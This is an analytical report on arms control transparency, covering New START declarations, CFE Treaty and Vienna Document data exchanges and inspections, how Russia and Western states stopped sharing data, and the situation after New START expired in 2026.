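In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen calculated that 144 of the American warheads and 76 of the Russian ones came from the rule on bombers. Fewer than half of the 144 American bombers had a nuclear mission, and the rest counted because they still carried certain equipment. He estimated that there were 300 or fewer real bomber weapons at American bases.

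His own earlier estimates had been off by only four for American warheads and by 122 for Russian warheads on missiles. An outsider using public sources could therefore come very close on the American force and fairly close on the Russian one. This makes the declarations somewhat more credible, but the evidence is weak because an outsider could not have spotted a modest amount of cheating.

The Russian total rose to 1,796 warheads in the data for September 2016, well above the limit of 1,550, before dropping to 1,444 in February 2018. This did not violate the treaty, because the limits took effect only then, seven years after the treaty did. An observer who had only the 2016 figure might have concluded that Russia was about to break the treaty.

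In the data for 1 March 2022, the United States declared 1,515 warheads on 686 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,474 warheads on 526. This was one of the last exchanges before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. It took place days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Bugos quotes Kristensen calling the continued cooperation "nothing short of amazing". Neither side had checked the other's declarations on site since March 2020, when they paused inspections because of the pandemic.

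### Who could see the data

START I allowed far more publication than New START did. According to the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), either side could publish most notifications, including the other side's six-monthly data, three months after the events they described. For sensitive subjects, such as the movements of mobile missiles, the state that sent the information could forbid publication indefinitely. The parties agreed to keep a few kinds of message secret, including reports of accidents and lists of unique identifiers.

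Under New START, the United States still gave an unclassified version of its own data to people who asked, and Kristensen usually put it online. The United States could no longer do the same with Russia's data.

Kristensen called the first public release "slim picking" because it consisted of six numbers, three for each country. Readers could see that Russia's deployed missiles and bombers had fallen from 630 in the last START I data to 521, but not which missiles Russia had retired. He credited the new treaty with one improvement, publishing the number of warheads actually on missiles. He worried that uncertainty about the two largest arsenals would make other nuclear states more reluctant to join future talks.

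There is also a decent case for secrecy, since publication added nothing to verification and could help hostile third parties. The START I delay on reports of mobile missiles fits this view, because a launcher's position is dangerous to reveal at the time but of very little use to an enemy three months later. Given the Russian objections that Kristensen had heard of, confidentiality may also have made it easier to get detailed declarations from the Russian military.

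These arguments are stronger for locations and serial numbers than for totals by missile type. The United States had released such totals for both countries on request until 2009, so it is hard to see what new danger releasing them posed in 2011. The change most likely happened because Russia wanted it and the United States did not think the point worth contesting.

### What neither side had to declare

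By Kristensen's 2011 estimates, the totals declared under New START covered about a fifth of the American arsenal and perhaps a seventh of the Russian one. He estimated that the United States had about 8,500 warheads. Besides those on missiles and at bomber bases, these included about 2,290 strategic warheads in reserve, 760 shorter-range weapons and 3,500 warheads waiting to be dismantled. He thought Russia had up to 11,000, including 3,700 to 5,400 shorter-range weapons in storage.

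The reserve mattered because a state could put stored warheads back on its missiles. Kristensen read the first exchange as confirming that Russia normally loaded its missiles fully, while the United States left space on its missiles. If the treaty had broken down, the United States could therefore have added warheads faster than Russia. The limit of 800 launchers and bombers was meant to discourage a sudden build-up, but it did not cover stored warheads.

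The omissions also had a practical cause. START verification relied on objects that are large, visible to satellites and kept at known bases. A stored warhead is small and needs no launcher, and inspectors who examined one closely might learn how it worked. Shorter-range weapons pose a further problem because many of their launchers also fire conventional ammunition. The 2010 US commentary named stored warheads and shorter-range weapons as subjects for the next negotiation, which never produced a treaty.

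The treaty also had a gap for new kinds of weapon. New missiles and bombers that met its definitions counted automatically. If one side developed some other strategic weapon, the other could raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that normally met twice a year. But if the owner denied that a non-nuclear weapon was covered, the owner only had to discuss the matter and could deploy the weapon in the meantime. By the first Trump administration, this had become a serious complaint about the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials told Congress that Russia was developing strategic weapons that would not count and was expanding its stock of shorter-range weapons.

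### Compliance and the converted launchers

The Congressional Research Service reports that both sides had made the required reductions by the 5 February 2018 deadline. A year later Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that both were complying with New START.

Russia objected to how the United States got below the limits. According to NTI, Washington announced in 2014 that it would convert 56 missile tubes, four on each of its missile submarines, and remove nuclear weapons from 30 B-52 bombers. Converted launchers and bombers no longer counted towards the limit of 800. Russia disputed whether the United States had made all of them unable to carry nuclear weapons. If the US total was exactly 800, counting those 86 again would raise it to 886.

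The treaty's drafters had expected some difficulty over conversions. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that a state had to exhibit the first item it converted and show how it differed from the nuclear version. Inspectors could later examine other converted items and check that none had been changed back. A converted bomber had to look or work differently from a nuclear one, but the difference did not have to be visible to satellites. The United States had told Russia that it would keep nuclear and non-nuclear B-52s together at one base, so Russian inspectors had to be able to tell them apart up close.

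Data and inspections could not settle this argument. The two governments could agree on the number of tubes, and their engineers could examine the same tube, but still disagree about how easily the US Navy could restore it. The earlier disputes over the Backfire bomber and the Warsaw Pact's soldiers had also been about what to count. The two sides could discuss the issue in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, but they were its only members, so nobody could break a tie.

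The two sides kept exchanging data for years despite the quarrel. But when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, its foreign ministry accused the United States of "seriously violating" the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the accusations baseless and pointed out that Russia was itself refusing inspections.

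## What the Vienna Document and the CFE Treaty required on conventional forces

An army is harder to describe in a database than a missile force, because it has many units that train, move and change their equipment throughout the year. In November 1990, governments in Europe and North America agreed on two ways to describe their armies. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty, which limited heavy weapons. A larger group of 34 states, including neutral countries, adopted the first Vienna Document, which set no limits. Both agreements went well beyond the European confidence-building measures of 1975, which had covered only a strip of Soviet territory 250 kilometres deep.

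### The annual exchange under the Vienna Document

By 15 December each year, every participating state sends the others a list of its forces, valid from 1 January. The list follows the chain of command down to the brigade or regiment, a unit that typically has a few thousand soldiers. For each land combat unit, the state gives its name, the headquarters above it, its normal peacetime location and whether it is active. The state also reports how many major weapons of each type the unit has, including tanks, armoured combat vehicles and heavy guns.

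The personnel figure is the authorised peacetime strength, which counts posts rather than people. A brigade with 4,000 posts and 2,500 soldiers would correctly declare 4,000. States must also report plans to keep an active combat unit more than 1,500 troops above its authorised strength for more than 21 days. This brigade could fill its 1,500 vacant posts without reporting it, because it would not exceed its authorised strength.

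States supply technical data and photographs once for each type of weapon, and do the same for new types as they enter service. The data on a tank include its weight and the calibre of its main gun. The first state to deploy a new type in the zone must also show it to the others, normally within a year.

States report which major weapons they plan to deploy in the coming year, and whether these will replace older ones or add to them. In a separate return on defence planning, they describe their military policy, budget and planned changes to their forces. Neighbouring states can compare one year's plans with the next year's list of units, even though they cannot inspect intentions.

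### Forces outside the zone

The Vienna Document applies to Europe as far east as the Urals and to the Central Asian members of the OSCE. The United States and Canada take part, but their own territory is outside this zone, as is Russia east of the Urals. The United States therefore reports an armoured brigade in Bavaria but not one in Texas, and Russia does not report a brigade near Novosibirsk.

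The Vienna Document also leaves out most naval forces. States list their amphibious units and land-based naval aircraft, but not their ships or submarines. The Arms Control Association notes that exercises at sea or in the air are generally not covered unless they involve an amphibious landing, a helicopter landing or a parachute assault. A fleet can therefore gather off a neighbour's coast without appearing in any report under the document.

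### Evaluation visits and inspections

States can check the annual data through evaluation visits. A small team goes to a declared unit at its peacetime base, hears a briefing from the commander and compares what it sees with the declaration. Each state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units, or part of 60, that it reports, with a minimum of one and a maximum of 15. A state that reports 200 units must therefore accept four.

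States use inspections, by contrast, to find out whether another state is holding an exercise that it should have announced. The inspecting state chooses an area rather than a unit and gives at least 36 hours' notice. Its team has 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground and the air, but the host can keep it away from sensitive points. A state must announce an exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. If an exercise has at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the host must also invite observers.

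No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. More than 50 other states may want to inspect it, and the places go to whoever asks first. Three requests in January can therefore leave no inspections available if a crisis arises in November.

An encyclopedia entry, *Vienna Document*, gives an average of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012. If each of the 55 current participants with territory in the zone accepted three inspections a year, the total would be 165. The average is a little over half of that, but it is a poor guide to how scarce inspection slots are in the countries that others most want to inspect, since few states are likely to compete for slots in countries such as Luxembourg.

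A chapter added to the Vienna Document in 1999 encourages states to agree with their neighbours on lower thresholds for announcing and observing exercises. The German Federal Foreign Office also mentions bilateral visits in addition to the quota. Governments have to agree to these arrangements, so they are least likely to help where relations are bad.

### What the CFE Treaty added

The CFE Treaty used the same December deadline but required more detail about equipment. Under its *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, each state gave the coordinates of its brigades and regiments, and of any battalion at a separate location. It also listed storage sites, repair units, training establishments and military airfields.

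The lists included look-alikes, vehicles that resembled armoured personnel carriers or infantry fighting vehicles but did not count towards the limits. If the lists had omitted them, an analyst who saw 40 tracked vehicles on a satellite photograph might have mistaken ten look-alikes among them for evidence of a violation.

States also had to report changes between the annual exchanges. If a unit's holdings in any limited category rose or fell by 10 percent or more, its government had five days to report it. For a battalion with 30 tanks, three more would have been enough. Governments had to give 42 days' notice of permanent changes to the structure of their forces. If they removed all the relevant equipment from a base that their forces still used, they had to keep reporting the base's location for three years, so other states could watch it in case the equipment came back.

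States disclosed less about some holdings. They gave only national totals for equipment used solely in research, and only totals for each region for armoured personnel carriers belonging to internal security forces. Their reports of equipment entering and leaving the treaty area omitted anything that left and returned within seven days.

The extra detail helped states check compliance with the treaty's legal limits. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) lists the ceilings for each alliance between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The treaty also set lower ceilings for smaller areas. In the centre of Europe, for example, each side could have up to 7,500 tanks in active units. These regional limits were meant to stop either alliance from massing weapons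 near the border for a surprise attack. Checking them required knowing where each side's tanks were, as well as how many it had.

The treaty did not limit the number of soldiers. Governments promised separately not to increase their forces while they negotiated about personnel. This let them avoid the question that had blocked the earlier Vienna troop talks, and they finished the treaty in 20 months. The parties could also define tanks in technical terms that inspectors could check on the spot.

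### How many inspections the CFE Treaty allowed

CFE inspectors visited "objects of verification", a term that covered most declared units and sites with treaty-limited weapons. The *Protocol on Inspection* set each state's inspection quota as a percentage of its objects of verification. The last column of the table shows the quota for an imaginary state with 200 objects.

| Period | Share of objects open to inspection | Inspections with 200 objects |
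|---|---|---|
| First 120 days after entry into force | 20% | 40 |
| Three years of reductions | 10% a year | 20 a year |
| 120 days after the reductions | 20% | 40 |
| Rest of the treaty's life | 15% a year | 30 a year |

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains the uneven numbers. Inspectors needed to check the first declarations at the start, and after the reductions they needed to check that each state had met its limits. In between, they could watch weapons being destroyed as often as they liked without using up any of the quota.

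By comparison, a state with 200 units would receive four evaluation visits a year under the Vienna Document. If inspectors used all four visits and chose units at random each year, a given unit would have about a 10% chance of at least one visit in five years. Under the permanent CFE quota, the chance would be about 56%. The comparison is rough because the two agreements defined units slightly differently, but the difference is large enough to matter. A commander who expected no visitors for decades would have much less reason to keep his equipment in line with the declaration.

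CFE inspectors could also travel more efficiently, since a team had enough time to inspect six sites on a single trip. It had 48 hours for the first site and 36 for each one after that, up to ten days in all.

A state could not refuse an inspection of a declared site. States could also request challenge inspections of other areas, up to 65 square kilometres, to look for undeclared weapons. The inspected state could refuse these, and each one that took place used up part of the ordinary quota. The right of refusal was a significant weakness, because a government hiding tanks would presumably hide them outside its declared bases.

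The protocol also barred states from inspecting any one member of their own alliance more than five times a year. This made it harder for allies to use up one another's quotas with friendly visits. But Koulik and Kokoski point out that the treaty kept its alliance structure after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Poland and the Soviet Union therefore remained in the same group, and the rule limited Poland's inspections of the Soviet army, which was probably the army it worried about most.

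By the late 1990s, the parties to the CFE Treaty had eliminated 58,000 weapons and carried out about 3,000 on-site inspections under it, according to Zellner and Dunay in *When the Past Meets the Future*. Watson (2020) gives later totals of more than 70,000 weapons and more than 5,000 inspections. These totals are good evidence that the parties took the treaty seriously, but they don't show how many weapons, if any, went uncounted.

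The limits also let the parties use the data to check compliance. When the ceilings took effect in November 1995, most of the 30 parties complied, according to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*. Russia was within its overall limits but had too many weapons in the flank zone, which included the Caucasus. The parties settled the matter at a conference in May 1996. Azerbaijan declared more equipment than it was allowed, but the other parties did not manage to end the violation, and it was still over its limits in 2010.

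### The Soviet equipment beyond the Urals

The CFE data caused a serious dispute before the treaty entered into force. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals. This broke no rule, because the treaty was not yet in force and did not cover that area. If the equipment had stayed in Europe, it would have counted towards the treaty's limits, and the Soviet Union would have had to destroy much of it. Western governments worried that the Soviet Union could bring the equipment back in a crisis.

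The Soviet Union had also transferred three army divisions to the navy, as coastal defence forces, and argued that their weapons did not count because the talks had excluded naval forces. The other parties rejected this because they read the treaty as covering all tanks and guns on land in the area, whichever service owned them.

The treaty's wording supported the other parties. According to the US commentary on inspections, the limits covered the equipment of naval infantry, even though these forces were not objects of verification. Inspectors could reach them only through challenge inspections, which a state could refuse. If the Soviet argument had succeeded, a government could have exempted a division's weapons from the limits by placing the division under a different ministry department or commander.

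The two sides settled both questions on 14 June 1991. In a legally binding statement, the Soviet government agreed to cut its other forces in the area by as many weapons as its naval infantry and coastal defence units had held at signing, about 3,700. It also made a political commitment to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995, and not to build up a strategic reserve from the rest.

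The settlement made up for only part of the equipment the Soviet Union had moved, and the pledge about the eastern stocks had less legal force than the treaty. The pledge was still a considerable concession, since the Soviet Union had no duty to destroy those weapons. The other parties' one strong means of pressure was the ability to delay ratification.

### The Global Exchange of Military Information

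A third scheme, the Global Exchange of Military Information, also covers forces outside Europe. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the OSCE, adopted it in November 1994, and it took effect in 1995. It is politically binding. The CSCE's *Global Exchange of Military Information* (1994) requires states to report by 30 April each year on their conventional forces "on their territory as well as worldwide".

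The scheme covers Russian forces in Siberia and American forces in the United States. It also covers surface warships over 400 tons and submarines over 50 tons, which neither the Vienna Document nor the CFE Treaty includes. States report how many weapons in each category entered service in the past year through imports and how many through national production. A country therefore has to report the tanks it builds for itself, which it can leave out of its return on transfers to the UN Register.

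The personnel data include separate figures for conscripts and professionals and a breakdown of active soldiers by rank. They cover both authorised posts and the people actually on duty.

The scheme is weak because its figures are broad and unverified. For land forces at home, states report weapons only down to the level of an army, or the next command below if they have no armies. For forces abroad, they give totals for each service and region. The CSCE text sets no limits and rules out verification, although states may ask one another for clarification. These choices probably made the scheme easier to accept, since a government could report its entire navy without admitting inspectors.

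The text has no rule on publication. In practice, states send their reports to one another, so outsiders have no complete public set to compare with other estimates.

### What a neighbour learned about one brigade

Belarus has a mechanised brigade in Grodno, near the Polish border. *Hungarian inspection team in Belarus*, an article on the Hungarian military website Honvedelem.hu, describes how three Hungarians and a Danish guest visited the brigade for an evaluation under the Vienna Document. They wanted to confirm that Belarus had given the other states correct information about the unit.

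The table shows what Poland could learn about such a brigade when each of the three schemes was working.

| Information | Vienna Document | CFE Treaty | Global Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and place in the chain of command | Yes | Yes | No, only larger formations |
| Location | Headquarters | Headquarters and any separate battalions, with coordinates | No |
| Soldiers | Authorised peacetime strength | No | Only within a larger total |
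| Tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery | Number of each type | Number of each type, including at separate battalions | Only within a larger total |
| Changes during the year | Planned increases of more than 1,500 troops above authorised strength, for more than 21 days | Changes of 10% or more, within five days | No |
| On-site check | Evaluation visit | Inspection, with no right of refusal | None |

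Poland would need the Vienna Document to learn how many soldiers the brigade was supposed to have, and the CFE Treaty to learn that one of its battalions was at another base or had just received new tanks. The Global Exchange would add almost nothing about the brigade, but would be more useful for working out how many tanks the whole Belarusian army had and whether that number was growing.

Lithuania is also close to Grodno but never joined the CFE Treaty, so it received data only through the Vienna Document and the Global Exchange. Even Poland could not learn from any of the schemes how well trained the soldiers were, whether the tanks worked, or where the brigade would be the following week.

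### Before the war of 2014

Russia had suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007, so its neighbours were no longer receiving the most detailed data when it seized Crimea in early 2014. The Vienna Document still applied, but it offered little help against a fast operation.

On 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a surprise exercise that it said involved about 150,000 troops. The Vienna Document normally requires a state to announce an exercise of that size 42 days in advance, but if the troops themselves have had no warning, the state only has to notify the others when the exercise begins. Armies have a legitimate need to test how quickly they can react, but the exception also lets a government lawfully move large forces when its neighbours most need notice. The day after the order, armed men took over the parliament building in Crimea.

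Some of the Russian troops in Crimea were already there, at Black Sea Fleet bases that Russia leased from Ukraine. Kyiv could have seen these troops on a list of Russian units, but the list could not have shown that they were about to leave their bases.

The Vienna Document was more useful afterwards. In March 2014 Ukraine invited unarmed military observers from other OSCE states, but armed men turned them back when they tried to enter Crimea. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification actions in Ukraine by October, while 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five in Russia. Ukraine wanted foreign witnesses and could invite as many as it liked, whereas Russia had little reason to accept more than its quota. Outsiders therefore saw much more of Ukraine than of Russia, which was preparing the attack.

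### Before the invasion of 2022

The build-up before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine took months, which gave other states more time to use the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities. A worried state can ask another to explain its activities, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can call a meeting with the other state, and then one with all participants. The participants can make recommendations but cannot order anyone to withdraw troops or admit inspectors.

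The Arms Control Association reports that many states tried to use the procedure during the Russian build-ups of April and December 2021. Russia did not attend a meeting that Ukraine called in April. On 11 February 2022, before the invasion on 24 February, Ukraine asked for another explanation. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said on 13 February that Russia had not answered.

Kuleba could treat the lack of an answer as a warning, but it was ambiguous because Russia had also been uncooperative in April 2021 and then withdrew some of its troops without invading. The procedure would probably work better for a misunderstanding, where the state being questioned has a harmless explanation and wants to reassure the others.

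On-site checks were also weaker than usual. Many states had stopped hosting inspections in 2020, citing the pandemic, although the electronic data exchanges continued. Russia could still inspect NATO forces under the Vienna Document while it prepared for war. On 21 and 22 December 2021, Russian inspectors visited American forces in Bavaria, heard briefings about several units and flew over two training areas, according to the Kaiserslautern American, a newspaper for the American military community in Germany. By then Western officials were warning publicly about a Russian invasion.

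The annual Vienna exchange also omitted Russian units based east of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had moved the equipment disputed in 1990. Some of the units that gathered in Belarus in early 2022 came from bases in the Far East, thousands of kilometres outside the zone. The Global Exchange would have included them only in broad totals.

The clearest warnings came from American and British intelligence and from commercial satellite images. The Vienna Document data may have helped analysts recognise units that were away from home, because it listed their normal bases and equipment, but the United States could probably have identified most of them without it.

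Even perfect data would not have settled the main argument of early 2022, which was whether President Putin would use the Russian troops. Many European officials knew the troops were there and still doubted that he would. A declaration of holdings can help a neighbour judge what an army is able to do, but it doesn't show what the government has decided.

Like Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan have pulled back. They apply the Vienna Document only in part, which the German Federal Foreign Office links to the fighting of recent years.

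## How the exchanges between Russia and the West stopped

Russia stopped supplying its CFE data in 2007 and its Vienna Document and New START data in the winter of 2022–2023. Its officials' stated reasons ranged from American missile defences to fear of how Ukraine's army might use a list of Russian units. Some Western governments responded by withholding their own data, though not always quickly.

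### The CFE Treaty

The dispute over the CFE Treaty was largely about which version should apply. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the ceilings for the two old alliances with national ones, and Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Giveh and Kimball recount in *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (2023) that the United States and its allies would not ratify the new version while those forces remained. Russia complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had no CFE limits, and wanted to drop the limits on its own forces in the flank zone.

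In April 2007 Putin told parliament that he was informally suspending the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe because of a NATO "build up" (JURIST, *Russia suspends participation in Europe arms treaty*, 2007). He formalised the suspension by decree on 13 July (*Statement issued by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*, 2007). The Kremlin cited "extraordinary circumstances" that affected Russia's security. JURIST took this to mean American plans to put parts of a missile defence system in Poland and the Czech Republic.

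The decree ended the limits on Russian weapons and barred NATO inspectors from Russian bases. It took effect in December, 150 days after Russia gave notice, according to Dawn's *Russia pulls out of key arms treaty* (2007). Sergei Kislyak, a deputy foreign minister, said Russia was not "closing the door", RFE/RL reported in *Russia Suspends Participation In Key Arms Treaty* (2007). NATO (2007) regretted the decision and said that 25 of the 30 parties had supported its proposals at a recent conference in Vienna.

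It was not clear that Russia had the right to suspend its participation in the CFE Treaty. *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* (Hollis, 2007) noted that Russia's decree raised the question of when a state may suspend its treaty obligations. In practice, Russia remained a party but no longer accepted the limits, the inspections or the duty to report.

NATO members continued to send Russia their data for about four years. In November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop, and its allies did the same. Russia left the treaty's consultative group in 2015.

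When Putin signed a law in May 2023 to withdraw formally from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Kremlin called the treaty "already dead". Russia's exit took effect on 7 November. Its foreign ministry blamed NATO for fomenting the war in Ukraine, admitting Finland and considering Sweden for membership, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Formally Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2023).

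NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty from 7 December. The US State Department said the allies should not be bound by a treaty that did not bind Russia, and that suspension would free the alliance to plan, deploy and exercise its forces. American officials added that individual allies could still exchange data voluntarily. Giveh and Kimball report that several soon announced which provisions they would keep.

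### The Vienna Document

In early 2022, before it invaded Ukraine, Russia cited the pandemic and announced that it would no longer host evaluation visits or inspections under the Vienna Document. In July Czechia suspended its commitments towards Russia. In November Ukraine told the other participants that it would not supply data for the 2023 exchange, which would have given the invading Russian army a list of Ukraine's brigades.

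Russia missed the December deadline. On 16 January 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, head of the Russian arms control delegation in Vienna, wrote that his government would not provide data for that year. He cited the Czech and Ukrainian decisions and argued that a Russian report sent to any state would "for sure end up in the hands of" those two.

Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*, dates the letter to January 2022. This must be a mistake, because the letter refers to Czech and Ukrainian decisions that TASS, the Russian state news agency, dates to July and November of that year. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members*, published in March 2023, gives the same day and month for the letter but no year.

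The year matters because a letter from January 2022 would mean that Russia stopped sharing its data five weeks before the invasion, and so could not have been responding to a Czech or Ukrainian refusal. The correct date makes the Russian account more plausible, but only in part. Russia had already turned inspectors away, and the German Federal Foreign Office dates the end of Russian implementation to March 2022, four months before Czechia acted.

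Nikolay Kobrinets, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, told TASS in March 2023 that Western countries were using verification to gather intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. He also complained that 29 states had sent some notifications late, that Bulgaria, Poland and France had not invited Russians to their bases, and that the Netherlands had taken Russia off its mailing list. He said Russia was not renouncing its obligations, but its next steps would depend on what the others did.

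The complaint about intelligence was the most serious. Ukraine would have liked to see Russia's annual data return, and Russia could not stop a friendly government from passing it on. However, knowing a unit's peacetime base is of limited use once the unit is fighting elsewhere, and Ukraine was already getting much fresher information from Western intelligence. The return might have revealed more about how much equipment Russia had lost and how fast it expected to replace it.

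Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, had made the argument more generally in August 2022, saying that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence. Soviet diplomats had said much the same about inspectors in 1959. Russia had accepted that risk for three decades, but it was now at war with one of the countries that received its data.

Most participants did not follow Russia. By February 2023, according to Rosa Hernández, 50 of the 57 had supplied their data for the year and four had done so late. Ukraine was one of the four, so it seems to have reported after all, though perhaps not to Russia. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years. The US State Department said the United States was still sending its information to every participant, including Russia.

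### New START

New START inspections never resumed after the pandemic pause of March 2020. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) says the United States was ready to host Russian inspectors from June 2022, but that Russia requested no visits and refused a US inspection that August. The two sides continued to exchange data and notifications through the first year of the war in Ukraine.

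Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, and the suspension took effect a week later. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), he argued that the two countries had signed earlier arms treaties when they trusted each other, and that this trust no longer existed. In the same speech he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and asked how it could now expect to inspect Russian military sites.

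The United States argued that the suspension had no legal force and that Russia was therefore violating the treaty. The United States called its own response "countermeasures", a term in international law for normally unlawful steps that a state may take to bring another state back into compliance. Countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible. The table shows how each channel closed.

| Channel | Russia | United States |
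|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused an American visit in August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas, 1 June 2023 |
| Six-monthly database | Withheld on 30 March 2023 | Withheld on 30 March 2023, after confirming that Russia would not send its own |
| Notifications | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry | Refused to meet to agree on the year's number of launches | Announced on 1 June 2023 that it would send none |
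| Notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |

The United States sent notifications for three months without getting any back. On 15 May 2023 it also published its aggregate numbers as of 1 March, citing strategic stability and transparency. These were a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia. Russia published nothing comparable.

### Withholding data as a sanction

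The American countermeasures are the clearest case of a government withholding data as a sanction. The US Department of State said that it wanted to induce Russia to comply again and would reverse the measures if Russia did. Russia never did, and a likely reason is that it had already decided it could manage without American data. When Putin suspended the treaty, he must have expected that the United States might stop sending its data, and he evidently thought that Russian secrecy was worth the loss. The countermeasures did at least stop Russia from receiving American data without providing its own.

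Tit-for-tat explains only some of what happened. Under the CFE Treaty, NATO members stopped sending data about four years after Russia did. Under the Vienna Document, most states kept reporting. Czechia's suspension looks like a sanction because it applied only to Russia, but Ukraine's announced refusal was more plausibly self-protection.

The war in Ukraine is also only a partial explanation. Russia stopped sharing CFE data in 2007, when it was not at war with any other party to the treaty, and it kept exchanging New START data for a year after the invasion. Russia had more to lose from ending New START. By 2007 it saw the CFE limits as unfair to its own forces, whereas New START limited American weapons aimed at Russia and gave it information about them. This may be why Russia dropped the CFE limits when it stopped sharing the data, but said it would keep to the New START limits.

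### What the New START limits rested on without data

After the exchanges stopped, both governments said they were still observing New START's numerical limits, according to Fox News (2026). Each could still check part of the other's claim by using satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers, so neither could have gone far beyond the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers without a good chance of the other noticing.

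For three years after the inspections stopped, each side relied on the other's declarations to judge compliance with the limit of 1,550 warheads, without being able to check them on site. After that, the two sides stopped exchanging the declarations too.

A small increase would have put either country over the limit of 1,550 warheads. By the March 2022 figures, one extra warhead on each of 36 American missiles, or on each of 77 Russian ones, would have been enough.

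A breach of that size would have made almost no military difference, which was some reason to believe neither side would bother. The larger worry was that a country might add several hundred warheads. Lynn Rusten, a former senior American arms control official, told Fox News in February 2026 that both countries could add that many to their existing missiles and bombers, but it would take time. Crews would have to move warheads out of storage and open many missiles, and the other side's intelligence services might notice the work.

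By Kristensen's reading of the 2011 data, American missiles had more room for extra warheads than Russian ones, so Russia probably had more reason to worry than the United States did. If that was still true, the Americans could be fairly confident about Russian warhead numbers after counting the missiles, but the Russians could not be as confident about the number of warheads on American submarines.

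By then, confidence that both sides were keeping to the warhead limit rested mostly on old data, intelligence and each side's judgement that the other had little to gain from cheating. That was enough to rule out a very large build-up, but not to show that either side was below 1,550 warheads.

### After New START expired

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits after the treaty expired, and Trump called it a "good idea", according to Kommersant's *Россия и США полгода живут без контроля над вооружениями* (2026). The offer was for one year and covered only the numerical limits, not inspections. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump eventually turned it down. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

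Trump called New START a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, citing China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's security council, replied that there would never be a treaty on such terms. Moscow argued that if China had to join, Britain and France should too.

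Accounts differ on whether the two governments made an informal deal. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast from two days after the treaty expired, discussed an Axios report that American envoys had agreed with the Russians in Abu Dhabi to stay within the limits for six months. Kommersant later reported such an agreement as fact. But in July, while the six months were still running, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Washington had chosen an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). In October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that the two countries had no unofficial understandings. If there was a deal, it was probably a loose one that neither government was willing to defend in public.

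According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia's position in August was that it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told the newspaper he had no information that the United States had exceeded the limits. This is only mildly reassuring, since an outsider would be unlikely to learn that a submarine had gone to sea with extra warheads.

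Lewis expected the United States to start loading more warheads onto its submarines as they returned to port. He also thought the navy could fairly easily restore the missile tubes it had disabled on them. His view lends some support to Russia's old complaint about these conversions.

The expiry also ended the treaty's agreed definitions, so two governments could both promise to stay below its old limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and mean different things. Outside experts put each country's total at about 1,700 in early 2026. Much of the apparent excess probably comes from the treaty's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead. Another example, from Lewis, is Oreshnik, a Russian missile that he says Putin treats as intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him.

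Some older agreements remain in force, including the one on missile launches, and the risk reduction centres still operate. These measures make it less likely that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but neither side learns from them how many weapons the other has.

In June Ryabkov said Moscow had seen some American signals about talks on strategic stability but no dialogue was under way, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting in November did little to change that. The dialogue promised there is to cover nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times. Trump, Putin and Xi also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

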